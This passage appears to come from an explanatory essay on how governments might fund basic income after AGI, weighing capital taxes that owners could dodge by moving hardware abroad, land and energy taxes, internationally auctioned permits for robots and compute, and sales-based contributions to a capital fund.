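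But owners can move hardware to countries with lower taxes. Suppose a data center earns $100 million a year before tax, and its country takes 40% while a neighbor takes 10%. Its owner would keep an extra $30 million a year by moving, so a move that cost $100 million would pay for itself in a little over three years. Or the owner could wait several years until the chips wear out or become obsolete, and install the replacements in the neighboring country. Growiec and colleagues therefore think capital taxes would often require countries to cooperate.

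Land can't leave, and electricity meters make energy use hard to hide, so one country could more easily tax either on its own. But less than 5% of income today comes from natural resources. With world output at $15,000 per person, even a 100% tax on that income would raise at most $750 per person a year. If output grew tenfold and the share stayed the same, the tax could raise up to $7,500, enough for the basics if they still cost $5,000. Like Henry George's land tax, it would raise more if land and energy became scarcer. A high energy tax could still drive machines abroad, but the electricity they no longer used would then be cheaper for everyone else.

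Governments could also charge owners before they build. Growiec and colleagues discuss a proposal by Larsen and colleagues for countries to agree to cap the production of robots and compute, auction permits to companies and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. Owners would find it harder to avoid a permit than a tax on later profits, which they could hide or shift abroad. But the plan needs an international agreement, because a country that didn't join could host the machines without requiring a permit.

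Another proposal would base each company's contribution to a basic capital fund on its sales within the country, wherever its machines were. This would work well while residents had money to spend, since a company could avoid paying only by giving up those customers. But after AGI, AI owners might sell mostly to one another, and they could easily stop selling to a country whose people had no income. The country would then have little to tax except its land and any shares its residents already held.
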